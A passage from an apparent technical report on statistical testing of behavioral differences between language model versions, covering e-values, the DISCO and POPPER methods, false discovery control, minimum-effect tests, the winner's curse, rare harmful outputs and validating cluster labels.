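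The proof also requires that K be fixed in advance, and an agent that invents hypotheses as it goes doesn't know K until it finishes. Counting the hypotheses afterwards can produce too many false reports. Suppose every hypothesis is false and the agent tests them one at a time, with bets that pay $10 on the first hypothesis with probability 1/10, $20 on the second with probability 1/20, and so on, and otherwise pay nothing. Each payoff is a valid e-value with an average of 1. If the agent stops at the first win and counts only the hypotheses tested so far, e-BH at 10 percent always accepts the winner. With up to 20 hypotheses, the chance of a false report is about 31 percent, because an early win keeps the count small, which lowers the e-value needed to accept it.

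The simple remedy is to set K, the number of hypotheses, to the largest number the budget allows, which is 30 for 900 queries in batches of 30. But an agent that spends several batches on each promising hypothesis may test only 12. At a 10 percent target, the threshold for accepting two hypotheses is 60 with K = 12 and 150 with K = 30, so two hypotheses at 125 would fail with the larger K.

### How DISCO counts only what it tested

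Madras and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, published a method that lets e-BH use the actual count. They call it DISCO, for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes. (An e-process is a running product of e-values.) Each round has six steps:

1. A selector, which is a language model, picks an earlier hypothesis to continue or writes a new one.
2. For a new hypothesis, an agent fixes the statistical test, the baseline rate and the direction. This plan applies to every later batch.
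3. A separate model call writes a batch of 20 to 50 new queries for the hypothesis.
4. The model under study answers them, a program or another model judges the answers, and the agent runs the planned test.
5. DISCO converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running product.
6. If the product has reached 50, or the hypothesis has had three batches, DISCO freezes it, and no later round can test it again. In the experiments with language models, it also drops any hypothesis whose product falls below 0.99.

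When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses it tested.

With κ = 0.5, a hypothesis with p = 0.01 in every batch would have a cumulative e-value of 5, then 25, then 125, and DISCO would then freeze it. A hypothesis with p = 0.3 in the first batch would have an e-value of 0.91, and DISCO would drop it immediately. About three-quarters of false hypotheses would drop out after the first batch, which leaves more queries for better ones.

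The guarantee depends on limiting what the selector knows. In the strict version, each part of the system sees only what it needs:

| Part | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | the task, earlier hypotheses, the number of batches each has had, and its coarse evidence level after each batch | answers, exact e-values |
| Query writer | the task, the hypothesis, queries already used for it | answers, results of earlier batches |
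| Testing agent | the new batch of answers, queries used earlier, coarse evidence levels | answers from earlier rounds |

The selector sees only which of three bins each e-value falls in: below 0.99, from 0.99 up to 50, or 50 and above. If it could see exact values, it might stop proposing new hypotheses when a false one stood at 45, which would keep K small just when a false hypothesis had a high e-value. With bins, it can't tell 45 from 3. Once the bin history of a false hypothesis is known, its exact e-value gives no further information about how many hypotheses the selector tests. Madras and colleagues can therefore compute the average e-value of a false hypothesis in the middle bin by simulation, without knowing K.

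The top bin has no upper limit, so they handle it differently and bound the probability that any false hypothesis gets there. The simplest version of the guarantee, with a single bin below the cap, is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H

E_A is the average final e-value of a false hypothesis that never reaches the cap, P_H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches it, and K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With κ = 0.5, a cap of 200 and up to 30 hypotheses, E_A is 1.00 and P_H is 0.00006, so a 5 percent setting gives a bound of 5.2 percent. With κ = 0.2 and a cap of 50, P_H is 0.0026 and the bound rises to about 12 percent, though a sharper calculation that uses the limit on queries lowers it to 6.8 percent. To guarantee 5 percent, the company would run the final e-BH step at a stricter setting. Finer bins give the selector more information but weaken the guarantee.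 With κ = 0.2, a cap of 200 and three bins, the bound is 28 percent.

Another version of the guarantee uses the bins observed in a finished run and is often tighter. In the experiments with language models, the bound on the chance that some false hypothesis had reached the cap averaged 4.1 percent for text tasks and 2.3 percent for image tasks. If none had, the expected share of discoveries that were false was at most 10 percent. The overall false discovery rate is therefore bounded at roughly 12 to 14 percent, a little above the stated target.

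The proof makes four assumptions. The company must choose the cap and the batch limit beforehand, and the selector must have access only to the bins. The p-values must be valid, with a known distribution when the null is true. The answer to a prompt must not depend on earlier prompts. This last condition holds for a fixed model without memory, but not for a chat service that changes halfway through the run.

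Valid p-values are the hardest condition to meet in practice. They become invalid when a verifier errs more on one version, or when a batch of 30 queries asks nearly the same question. Agents also choose unsuitable tests. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 statistical tasks on scientific data, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified outliers, applied linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. Setting the test plan before the first query stops an agent from switching tests to get a better result, but not from choosing the wrong test at the start.

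### Estimating the false share without an answer key

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with other methods on five tasks. In the two text tasks, the goal was to find the dishes for which a model writes a shorter recipe in English than in French, and the disputed topics on which it answers without hedging words. In the other three, it was to find when image models draw orange cats, draw right-handed people, and can complete a symmetrical pattern. Each run had 400 to 900 queries.

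Nobody has a complete list of these models' true behaviors, so Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rate by replication. They gave an independent agent only the text of a reported hypothesis and told it to try both to prove and to disprove it, using 100 new queries. One estimate counts every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.05 as false. This overstates the error rate when real effects are too small for 100 queries to confirm.

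Their main estimate uses a method by the statistician John Storey. The p-values of false hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5. True hypotheses rarely give p-values that high. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false hypotheses:

estimated false share = 2 × (number of p-values above 0.5) / (number of reported hypotheses)

If 3 of 20 reported behaviors have p-values above 0.5, the Storey estimate doubles that count and takes about 6 of the 20, or 30 percent, to be false. The estimate is too high when the truth is the opposite of what is claimed, because the p-values then cluster near 1 and each is counted twice. For example, when Madras and colleagues asked a model directly where it fails to hedge, a simple count found 81 percent of the resulting claims false, while the Storey estimate was 100 percent, the maximum.

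The table gives the average number of replicated findings per run and the Storey estimate of the false share. The e-BH methods and DISCO had a target of 10 percent.

| Method | Text: findings | Text: false | Images: findings | Images: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about itself | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Spread queries evenly over categories | 1.3 | 70% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Repeated samples from fewer categories | 2.2 | 63% | 2.6 | 59% |
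| Adaptive red teaming (seek out edge cases) | 3.1 | 45% | 3.7 | 51% |
| Investigator agent with a research log | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent, then e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Batch-by-batch search, e-BH with fixed K | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Report any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

The first five methods include no statistical test. Asking the model about itself takes the least effort but did worst. One image model's answer was that its accuracy would fall well below 90 percent on dense patterns and colored backgrounds, but it succeeded on 99 of 100 such images.

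Adding e-BH to these methods removed most of the errors but also, on average, 36 percent of the true discoveries. DISCO made over 60 percent more discoveries than the batch-by-batch search with a fixed K. That search is the closest comparison because the two methods differ mainly in how they count hypotheses and what the selector sees. On the handedness task, DISCO confirmed 13.2 findings and the batch-by-batch search confirmed 8.2, but on the symmetry task each confirmed about one.

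Hiding the answers from the selector did not hurt the search. Madras and colleagues also tested a version of DISCO that lets the selector see exact e-values and answers but has a weaker guarantee. On text tasks, it found 5.3 true behaviors per run, compared with 8.9 for the strict version. On image tasks, the two versions found about the same number. The strict version may have done better on text because its guarantee let it accept more hypotheses, so the result doesn't show that seeing the answers is useless.

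The method in the last row of the table tests each hypothesis at the 10 percent level. It doesn't guarantee control of the false discovery rate, yet its lists were almost free of errors. The test lets through a tenth of the false hypotheses, which adds few errors when most of the agent's proposals are true. In a simulation where true behaviors were rare, the method's false discovery rate exceeded the target at every level tried, while DISCO's stayed within it. A company that doesn't know how often its agent's proposals are true should not rely on this method.

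In the replication, the model that proposed the hypotheses also wrote the new queries and ran the new tests, so it could repeat its own mistakes. In three of the five tasks, a program checked the results by counting words, matching hedging terms or comparing pixels, which leaves little room for biased verification. In the other two, cat color and handedness, a model judged the images, so an error it made consistently would count as a successful replication.

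### What DISCO leaves unsolved

A finding may depend on how the queries were written. The finding that prompts about a gentle cat produce more orange cats than prompts about an angry one passed replication, but the same kind of agent wrote the prompts for that test. Madras and colleagues leave for later work whether findings transfer to other prompt setups. The company can test this by repeating the experiment with real users' prompts.

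Vague hypotheses are harder to handle because the discovery test and the replication may check different things. On the handedness task, 17 to 29 percent of the hypotheses in the lists from four of the five older methods were still false after e-BH, above the 10 percent target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of these hypotheses were not properly testable. One claim in the symmetry task compared vertical with horizontal and diagonal axes, although every test image had a vertical axis. DISCO instructs its selector to state the measurement and the baseline, and filters out hypotheses that lack this detail, so a true but vaguely worded hypothesis may never be tested.

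An agent can reword a hypothesis, but the new version starts again at $1, needs new queries and adds one to K. Madras and colleagues list reusing data and modifying hypotheses as open questions.

The published settings also suit large effects. The rate of unrequested warnings differs by 8 points between the company's versions. With 30 prompts per batch, that difference is about one standard error, so a typical batch would give a p-value near 0.16 and an e-value of 1.25. Three such batches would give a combined e-value of about 2, far below the cap of 50. A difference of 40 points, such as a rise from 20 to 60 percent on medication questions, would typically give an e-value of about 30 from one batch and pass the cap with the next. To find 8-point differences, the company would need batches of several hundred prompts.

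### Testing one broad hypothesis through its consequences

DISCO tests each hypothesis directly, while POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), tests one broad hypothesis through several narrower ones. One agent derives a measurable consequence and designs a test, and another runs it. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value with the same κp^(κ−1) formula and multiplies the e-values. It accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a 10 percent error rate.

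In one example, the agent tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2. A test of protein interactions gave p = 1, which cut the product to 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave p = 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The agent could not complete its third test, and judging from the published figures, this halved the product again. A test of rare gene variants then gave p = 0.00047, which raised the product to 30.8, enough to accept the hypothesis.

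The guarantee requires that if the broad hypothesis is false, every narrower one is false too. A separate model rates how well each proposed test meets this requirement and discards weak ones. On data that Huang and colleagues shuffled to remove any real effect, POPPER made false claims in 8 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, against a target of 10 percent. Without this check, the rate was 13 to 34 percent. With Fisher's method in place of e-values, it was 17 to 31 percent. Fisher's method is an older way to combine p-values that assumes independent tests and no early stopping.

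POPPER performed about as well as nine biology and statistics specialists, though nine people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and it worked 9.7 times faster. It depends on a capable model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, the false claim rate was 78 percent on one dataset. Among the failures that Huang and colleagues classified, 36 percent came from misreading a p-value and 17 percent from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis.

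The requirement is hard to meet for claims about model behavior. Suppose the company tests "the new version is more cautious" by counting refusals, warnings and referrals to a doctor. Warnings can become more common just because the answers are longer, so a version that is no more cautious could still pass the warning test. One strong result can also lift the whole product above the threshold, and POPPER would then accept the broad claim even if refusals and referrals had not changed. Madras and colleagues decided against narrower hypotheses because general claims about behavior may lack the logical structure that POPPER needs.

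POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time, and Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. But the final product of POPPER's e-values is itself a valid e-value, so a company with many broad hypotheses could apply e-BH to these products. The product of 30.8 for ZAP70 is enough if that is the only hypothesis, but if it were the only strong result among 20, the product would need to reach 200.

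## Differences that are real but too small to matter

Even if the company handles verifier errors and multiple testing correctly, its list of confirmed findings may consist mostly of differences that nobody would notice. Suppose the old version opens by restating the question in 50 percent of its answers and the new version does so in 51 percent. The evidence for this one-point difference depends on how many answers the company collects:

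| Answers per version | Standard error, in points | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 500,000 | 0.10 | 10 | about 10⁻²³ |

Two versions of a model almost never do anything at exactly the same rate. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which introduces a toolkit for comparing language systems, explains that when the null hypothesis is false, the p-value approaches zero as the sample grows. A company that can generate enough answers could therefore confirm almost every predicate in one direction or the other, even when the difference is too small to matter. Geneticists already have this problem. *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019) compared the activity of 17,932 genes in breast tumors and normal tissue, and found that 13,784 of them differed at a false discovery rate of 5 percent. A list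 that long is little help to a biologist who can follow up only twenty genes.

### Frequency, accuracy and AUC

V is the simplest measure of size, but the same V can describe very different behaviors. Kempf and colleagues split it into two parts. Their judge model sees both models' answers to a prompt and picks the one that shows the behavior more strongly, or neither. On held-out prompts, they calculate

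frequency = prompts where the judge picks an answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it picks the predicted model's answer / prompts where it picks an answer

In the running example, exactly one version adds an unrequested warning on 100 of the 500 test prompts, and on 70 of those it is the new version. Frequency is 20 percent and accuracy is 70 percent. The 80 prompts on which both versions warn don't count toward frequency, because the judge has no reason to prefer either answer. With yes-or-no judgments, the two measures combine into V:

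V = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1) = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

Kempf and colleagues compare two behaviors that both have a V of 0.10. One separates two models on only 10 percent of prompts, but always correctly. The other applies to every prompt but points to the right model only 55 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss.

Pope and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other. It suits a verifier that scores answers from 0 to 100, because the analyst doesn't have to choose a cutoff. For a yes-or-no predicate, with ties counting as half, AUC equals 0.5 + V/2. The warnings have an AUC of 0.54, and both of the behaviors that Kempf and colleagues compare have an AUC of 0.55, so AUC hides the same distinction as V. The weakest hypotheses that passed Pope and colleagues' test had AUCs of only about 0.57 to 0.62.

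The next table gives some of Kempf and colleagues' findings, with V calculated from the other two columns. The first three rows compare a Qwen model with the copy trained on risky financial advice. The last two compare the stable and preview releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained copy gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
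| The trained copy makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| The trained copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| The preview release uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 |
| The preview release uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 |

Harmful advice is the most important finding but has the smallest V in the table, so sorting by V would rank it below the finding about headings. It rests on 17 of 500 prompts. The 95 percent intervals are about 80 to 100 percent for its accuracy and about 2 to 5 percent for its frequency.

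The measured size of a finding also depends on its wording. The other discovery method that Kempf and colleagues tested described the same tendency as giving advice that is counterintuitive, potentially harmful or against common best practices, often overconfidently. That hypothesis had a frequency of 17.2 percent and an accuracy of 96.5 percent. Its broader wording covers milder cases, and perhaps answers that are merely too simple, so neither frequency is the rate at which the copy gives bad advice.

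Kempf and colleagues checked some of the judge's results with direct counts. Table markup appeared 13.2 percentage points more often in the preview release, close to the judge's V of 0.11. The trained copy's answers averaged 68.1 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 495.8 for the original model. The judge got the direction right, but it judged the copy's answer shorter on only about 78 percent of prompts, probably fewer than a token count would. The share of answers with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting format, rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. A hypothesis that also covered mathematical symbols, units and measurements had a V of 0.11, nearly twice the counted difference. These checks support the judge's results on format and length, but they don't show how well it recognizes harmful advice, which no program can count.

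A direct count also gives the size of a difference in units people understand. Most readers will understand "answers one-seventh as long" more easily than a V of 0.73.

### Testing against a minimum

To rule out trivial differences, the company can change the null hypothesis from V ≤ 0 to V ≤ δ, where δ is the smallest difference that would matter. This is a minimum-effect test:

z = (measured V − δ) / standard error

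For the warnings, V is 0.08 and the paired standard error is 0.020. A minimum rise of 3 points gives z = 2.5 and p = 0.006, while a minimum of 5 points gives z = 1.5 and p = 0.06. The company has good evidence that the rise exceeds 3 points, but not that it exceeds 5. The thresholds in the null hypotheses of Madras and colleagues play the same role as these minimums.

*Null regions* (Smiley, Glazier and Shoda, 2023) explains that a confidence interval gives the same answer. The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for the warnings is 4.1 to 11.9 points. The finding passes if the whole interval lies above the minimum, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5 percent. If the measured difference is below the minimum, the finding fails however large the sample is.

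Intervals can also show that a difference is too small to matter, which a large p-value can't do. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting a lower and an upper bound in advance, such as −3 and +3 points. If the data rule out differences beyond both bounds, the two versions are equivalent for practical purposes. With a 3-point minimum, the company might report:

| Predicate | Answers per version | Measured V, in points | 95 percent interval | Conclusion |
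|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds a warning nobody asked for | 500 | 8 | 4.1 to 11.9 | large enough to matter |
| restates the question | 500 | 1 | −5.2 to 7.2 | undecided |
| restates the question | 50,000 | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | real but too small to matter |

The company should publish the interval for every finding it tested, so that readers can apply their own minimum. A verifier's errors usually shrink the measured difference, so the company should compare the minimum with the corrected estimate instead of the raw one. An agent that keeps collecting answers until it has a result needs a sequential version of the test, such as the one in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025).

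### How many prompts a minimum requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference from zero. With a minimum, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / (true V − δ)²

As before, d is the new version's score on a prompt minus the old version's. The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In an example of Miller's, with a variance of 1/9 and no minimum, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The variance for the warnings is 0.19. If the true rise is 8 points, the company needs:

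| Minimum δ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 240 |
| 3 points | about 610 |
| 5 points | about 1,700 |
| 7 points | about 15,200 |

Testing a shortlist of four hypotheses takes about 40 percent more prompts if the company divides the error rate by four. The number of prompts required rises steeply as the true difference gets closer to the smallest difference that matters, so some borderline findings will stay undecided. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, drawing ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

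The smallest difference a dataset can detect depends on the dataset, so it shouldn't decide which differences matter. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, lists the smallest detectable difference between two models for 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.008 to 0.087. A true difference of 0.05 could matter to a hospital, but the benchmark with the 0.087 limit would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

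### Filtering a list by size

A company might instead run ordinary tests and then drop every finding whose estimated difference is below 3 points, but sampling error can push a smaller true difference above that cutoff. With a standard error of 2 points, a predicate whose true difference is 1 point will have an estimated difference of 3 points or more about 16 percent of the time. The cutoff that Dunlap and colleagues set for vibes has the same problem.

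Harrison and colleagues warn that filtering significant results by estimated size guarantees only that the differences are not zero. *edgeR v4*, a paper on software for analyzing gene activity, reports that combining significance and size cutoffs can also lose control of the false discovery rate. It is sounder to calculate each p-value against the smallest difference that matters and then apply Benjamini–Hochberg. A 10 percent false discovery rate then means that at most about 10 percent of the accepted differences are below that minimum.

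Harrison and colleagues also offer a method for people who can't settle on one minimum. It repeats the test and correction for a series of minimums, here 0, 1, 2, 3 points and so on, and records the largest minimum each finding passes. Sorting by this number puts the findings with the largest confirmed differences at the top.

Sorting by p-value gives a different order because a small difference in a behavior that varies little can have a smaller p-value than a large difference in one that varies a lot. With 500 answers per version, a rise from 0 to 4 percent is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, while a rise from 46 to 54 percent is about 2.5. In the breast cancer data, sorting by p-value put genes involved in cell division near the top, some of which had modest but consistent changes, while sorting by confirmed size put genes with much larger changes there, including several that affect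 the tissue around the tumor.

### Why the largest differences shrink

Suppose the new version apologizes 5 points more often than the old one. If the standard error is 2 points and the threshold is 3.5 standard errors, the company accepts the hypothesis only when the measured difference reaches 7 points. The true 5-point difference will therefore pass only when chance exaggerates it, an effect known as the winner's curse.

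| True difference, in points | Chance of acceptance | Average measured difference when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 8.0 |
| 8 | 70% | 9.0 |
| 12 | 99% | 12.0 |

Significant results overestimate the true effect on average unless the chance of detecting it is close to 100 percent, as *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* explains. A stricter correction for multiple tests reduces false findings but exaggerates the surviving differences more, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* argues for brain imaging. Without a correction, the accepted estimates for apologies would average 5.7 points instead of 8.0.

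Picking out the largest difference on a list causes a similar bias, even without a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it, which can be written as

expected overstatement = κ × (standard error)² / spread of the measured differences

The spread is a standard deviation, and κ is the average maximum of as many random z-values as there are hypotheses, about 2.75 for 200 hypotheses. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 4 points and each measurement has a standard error of 2, the largest measured difference is about 2.5 points too high on average. With a standard error of 4, it is nearly 8 points too high.

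The bias is easy to see when researchers repeat a study. *The projack*, a paper on correcting this bias, describes a search through 480,000 genetic markers for links with psoriasis in 2,750 people. When researchers measured ten of the strongest links again in 10,000 other people, all ten were weaker.

It also affects rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2 percent. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that this score is 0.9 points too high. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, found the top model on each draw, and measured how far its score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They then scaled the result to the full set. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, they ranked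 the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The company can correct its own estimates more simply because it can generate new answers. After accepting a hypothesis, it collects answers to new prompts and reports the difference measured on those alone. The luck that helped the hypothesis pass doesn't carry over to the new sample, so the new estimate is right on average. Averaging it with the old estimate would bring back part of the bias.

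The company should also not use the old estimate to plan the new sample. If it measured an 8-point difference in apologies and planned for a true difference of that size, it would collect about 240 prompts. If the true difference were 5 points, it would then have only a 42 percent chance of confirming the finding, and might wrongly conclude that the original difference was an accident.

A correction isn't always worthwhile. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments in which an analyst picks the best of several treatments and estimates its value. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when the differences were large. Corrections also make estimates less precise. If the company had no new prompts and split its 500 test prompts into halves, its intervals would be about 40 percent wider. Splitting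 the prompts would waste data for the 12-point difference in the table.

### Rare behaviors that do harm

A 3-point minimum would have discarded the most serious finding of Kempf and colleagues. Their harmful-advice hypothesis has a V of 3.4 points and a standard error of 0.8, so z is only about 0.5 against that minimum. Even smaller differences can matter. If the new version recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one answer per thousand and the old version never does, V is 0.001, or 0.1 points. If the company serves a million answers a day, users receive 1,000 of these dangerous recommendations every day. At the same volume, the 8-point rise in unrequested warnings adds 80,000 warnings a day, most of which take the reader a few seconds to read.

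A test on ordinary prompts will often miss such a behavior. With 500 answers, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose is about 39 percent, and raising it to 95 percent takes about 3,000. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their system may overlook rare failures because it examines typical answers. Targeted prompts, such as questions about medication, make the search much more efficient.

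Even prompts chosen to reveal a difference between models can fail to show it. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the hidden assumption that the user is a woman, they had a model rate how likely each of 1,000 ordinary prompts was to reveal it, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They drew 200 responses to each of the 57 from both models. The assumption appeared in under 7 percent of either model's responses, and the two rates did not differ significantly. Yet simple questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, did reveal it.

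Verifier errors also matter more for rare behaviors. If 10 of 10,000 answers contain a dangerous dose and the verifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless answers, it will flag about 100 harmless ones. People should read every flagged answer in cases like this. That is manageable for about 110 answers, but the company will still miss any dangerous dose that the verifier doesn't flag.

A company shouldn't release a new version just because it found no significant difference in a dangerous behavior. It can instead use a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't materially worse than the standard one. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by more than the company can tolerate, and the company releases it only if the test rejects that hypothesis. If people read n answers and find no dangerous dose, the rate is below about 3/n with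 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 answers with no dangerous dose, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

### Setting the minimum before the test

The company has to choose each minimum before it sees the test results. Otherwise, someone who knows that the interval for the warnings is 4.1 to 11.9 points could choose a minimum of 4 to make the finding count, or 5 to keep it from counting.

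Medical researchers can choose the smallest difference that matters by asking patients when they feel a change. For lower back pain on a 100-millimeter scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a minimum of 9 millimeters, the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". The company could similarly show people pairs of answers from model versions that differ by a known amount and find the smallest difference they notice.

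*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of comments on proposed software changes, set a minimum effect size for each test in its plan. It based one minimum on the size of an effect in an earlier round of the study. A past result shows what size is plausible, which isn't always the size that matters, though here both minimums were about one percentage point.

For harmful behaviors, the minimum can come from the number of cases the company would tolerate:

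minimum = extra cases tolerated per day / answers per day

The company's plan might look like this:

| Behavior | Minimum rise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| uses headings | 10 points | people did not notice smaller changes |
| adds a warning nobody asked for | 3 points | smaller rises did not increase complaints |
| recommends a dangerous dose | 0.001 points | the company would act on 10 extra cases a day in a million answers |

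No practical test on ordinary prompts can measure a rise of 0.001 points. The company should investigate any case of a dangerous dose that a person confirms.

The company can't set a minimum difference for each hypothesis before discovery, because it doesn't know what the proposer will write. It can define a few categories of harm in advance, set a minimum for each, and sort the hypotheses into them when it writes the final list. Whoever sorts them should see the wording of each hypothesis but not its measured difference on the discovery answers.

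Language models are not yet a good substitute for a person in judging which differences matter. Kempf and colleagues had three models rate how valuable each hypothesis would be if true, from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about the use of tables appropriately scored 1.0. Harmful advice scored 2.67 in one method's plain wording and 4.33 in the other's longer wording. The rating instructions also reward novelty and specificity, so a blunt description of a dangerous behavior can score lower than an elaborate one.

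## Testing whether a cluster label fits its cluster

Companies also describe a model by sorting its answers into groups and reporting the size of each, as in "4 percent of the new version's answers are apologies". A clustering program puts answers with similar embeddings into groups, called clusters. A language model then reads some answers from each cluster and writes a label for it.

Reporting a labeled cluster involves two claims. The first is that the cluster is a distinct kind of answer rather than an arbitrary slice of a continuous range. The second is that the label describes the answers in the cluster. Either claim can be true without the other, so each needs its own test.

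### Clusters in data that have no groups

Suppose the lengths of 500 answers follow a single bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. A program told to find two clusters will split them at about 200 words, and the halves will average about 240 and 160 words. An ordinary test puts this gap about 30 standard errors from zero, although the answers form only one group. The test assumes that the grouping didn't depend on the lengths, but the program split the answers by length.

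Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrate the problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* using 600 memory T cells, all a single type of immune cell. They sorted the cells into three clusters by gene activity. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters.

New data doesn't solve this problem. If the company collects 500 more answers and divides them at 200 words, the halves will again differ by about 80 words. The test correctly shows that answers above the cutoff are longer, but that would be true of any cutoff. Using simulated data with no real groups, Gao and colleagues clustered one part of the data, assigned the rest to the resulting clusters, and still got far too many small p-values.

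Fresh answers are enough for other questions. Once the company has fixed the clusters and a rule for assigning new answers to them, it can treat membership in a cluster like any other predicate. It can then use the held-out prompts to test whether the new version's answers fall into the cluster more often than the old version's. A difference would be real even if the cluster were an arbitrary grouping of answers.

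### Allowing for the clustering step

Selective inference corrects a p-value when the hypothesis came from the same data used to test it. Gao and colleagues' version calculates how often two clusters would be at least as far apart as the observed ones if their true averages were the same. The calculation includes only datasets in which the clustering algorithm would have produced the same two clusters.

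To find the relevant datasets, the method moves the two clusters together or apart on paper and checks at which distances the program would still find them. In the simplest case, it finds them at every distance above some minimum, and

corrected p = P(distance ≥ observed distance) / P(distance ≥ minimum distance)

Suppose each cluster has ten points measured on two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the cluster averages are 2 apart. The ordinary p-value is about 0.00005. If the program would find these clusters only at distances above 1.9, the corrected p-value is 0.38, because clustering already guarantees a gap almost as large as the one observed. If that threshold were 1, the corrected p-value would be 0.0006.

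For the T cells, the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues mixed 200 cells of each of three types, the clusters matched the types almost exactly, and every corrected p-value was below 10⁻²⁷. But the correction can miss real differences. In data on 107 penguins, three pairs of clusters from different species looked clearly separate. Their corrected p-values were still between 0.07 and 0.71, because the observed distances were close to the minimum.

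A small corrected p-value shows that two clusters differ, but not in which feature. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) and *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) provide tests of whether a particular feature truly separates two clusters. The method of Gao and colleagues assumes that measurements follow a bell curve around their averages, with a spread that is known or can be estimated. Text embeddings may not fit this assumption, so a company should treat the resulting p-values as approximate.

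### Whether the same clusters come back

Another check is to cluster again on slightly different data. Hierarchical clustering, for example, starts with every answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest, so one early merge can change all the later ones. The company can rerun the program on a random 80 percent of the answers and find the new cluster that best matches each old one. Suppose 320 of an old cluster's answers are in the sample, and the best match has 300 answers, 270 of them from the old cluster. The overlap is the 270 shared answers divided by the 350 answers in either cluster, or 77 percent. A cluster whose overlap is low in most reruns probably depends on which answers happened to be included.

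Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, randomize the clustering program itself. At each step, it picks a pair of clusters to merge at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance between them. In an example with 30 points from two true groups, they ran the program 100 times and most often estimated two clusters. The randomness also allows a valid p-value for every merge, and their tests detect real differences much more often than earlier selective methods. They also use these p-values to estimate the number of clusters while limiting the probability of estimating too many.

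Stability alone does not show that groups exist. A program that splits a single bell curve in two will cut near the middle every time. With 10,000 answers per sample, two independent runs would agree on how to classify about 99 percent of answers.

Some companies only want to sort answers into manageable groups, and for them an arbitrary cut may be good enough. The groups can still have accurate labels, as when a bell curve of answer lengths is split in half at 200 words and the upper half is labeled "longer than 200 words".

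### Testing the label on unseen answers

The label is a hypothesis about which answers belong to the cluster, and the company can test it in five steps:

1. Form the clusters and write the labels using discovery answers only.
2. Assign the test answers to the clusters by a fixed rule, such as the nearest cluster center.
3. Draw random members of the cluster and random non-members, including many from the nearest other cluster.
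4. Shuffle them and ask the verifier, one answer at a time, whether the label fits. Don't show it the cluster assignments.
5. Calculate precision and recall.

Recall is the share of answers in the cluster that fit the label. Precision is the share of answers fitting the label that are in the cluster. A label that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision.

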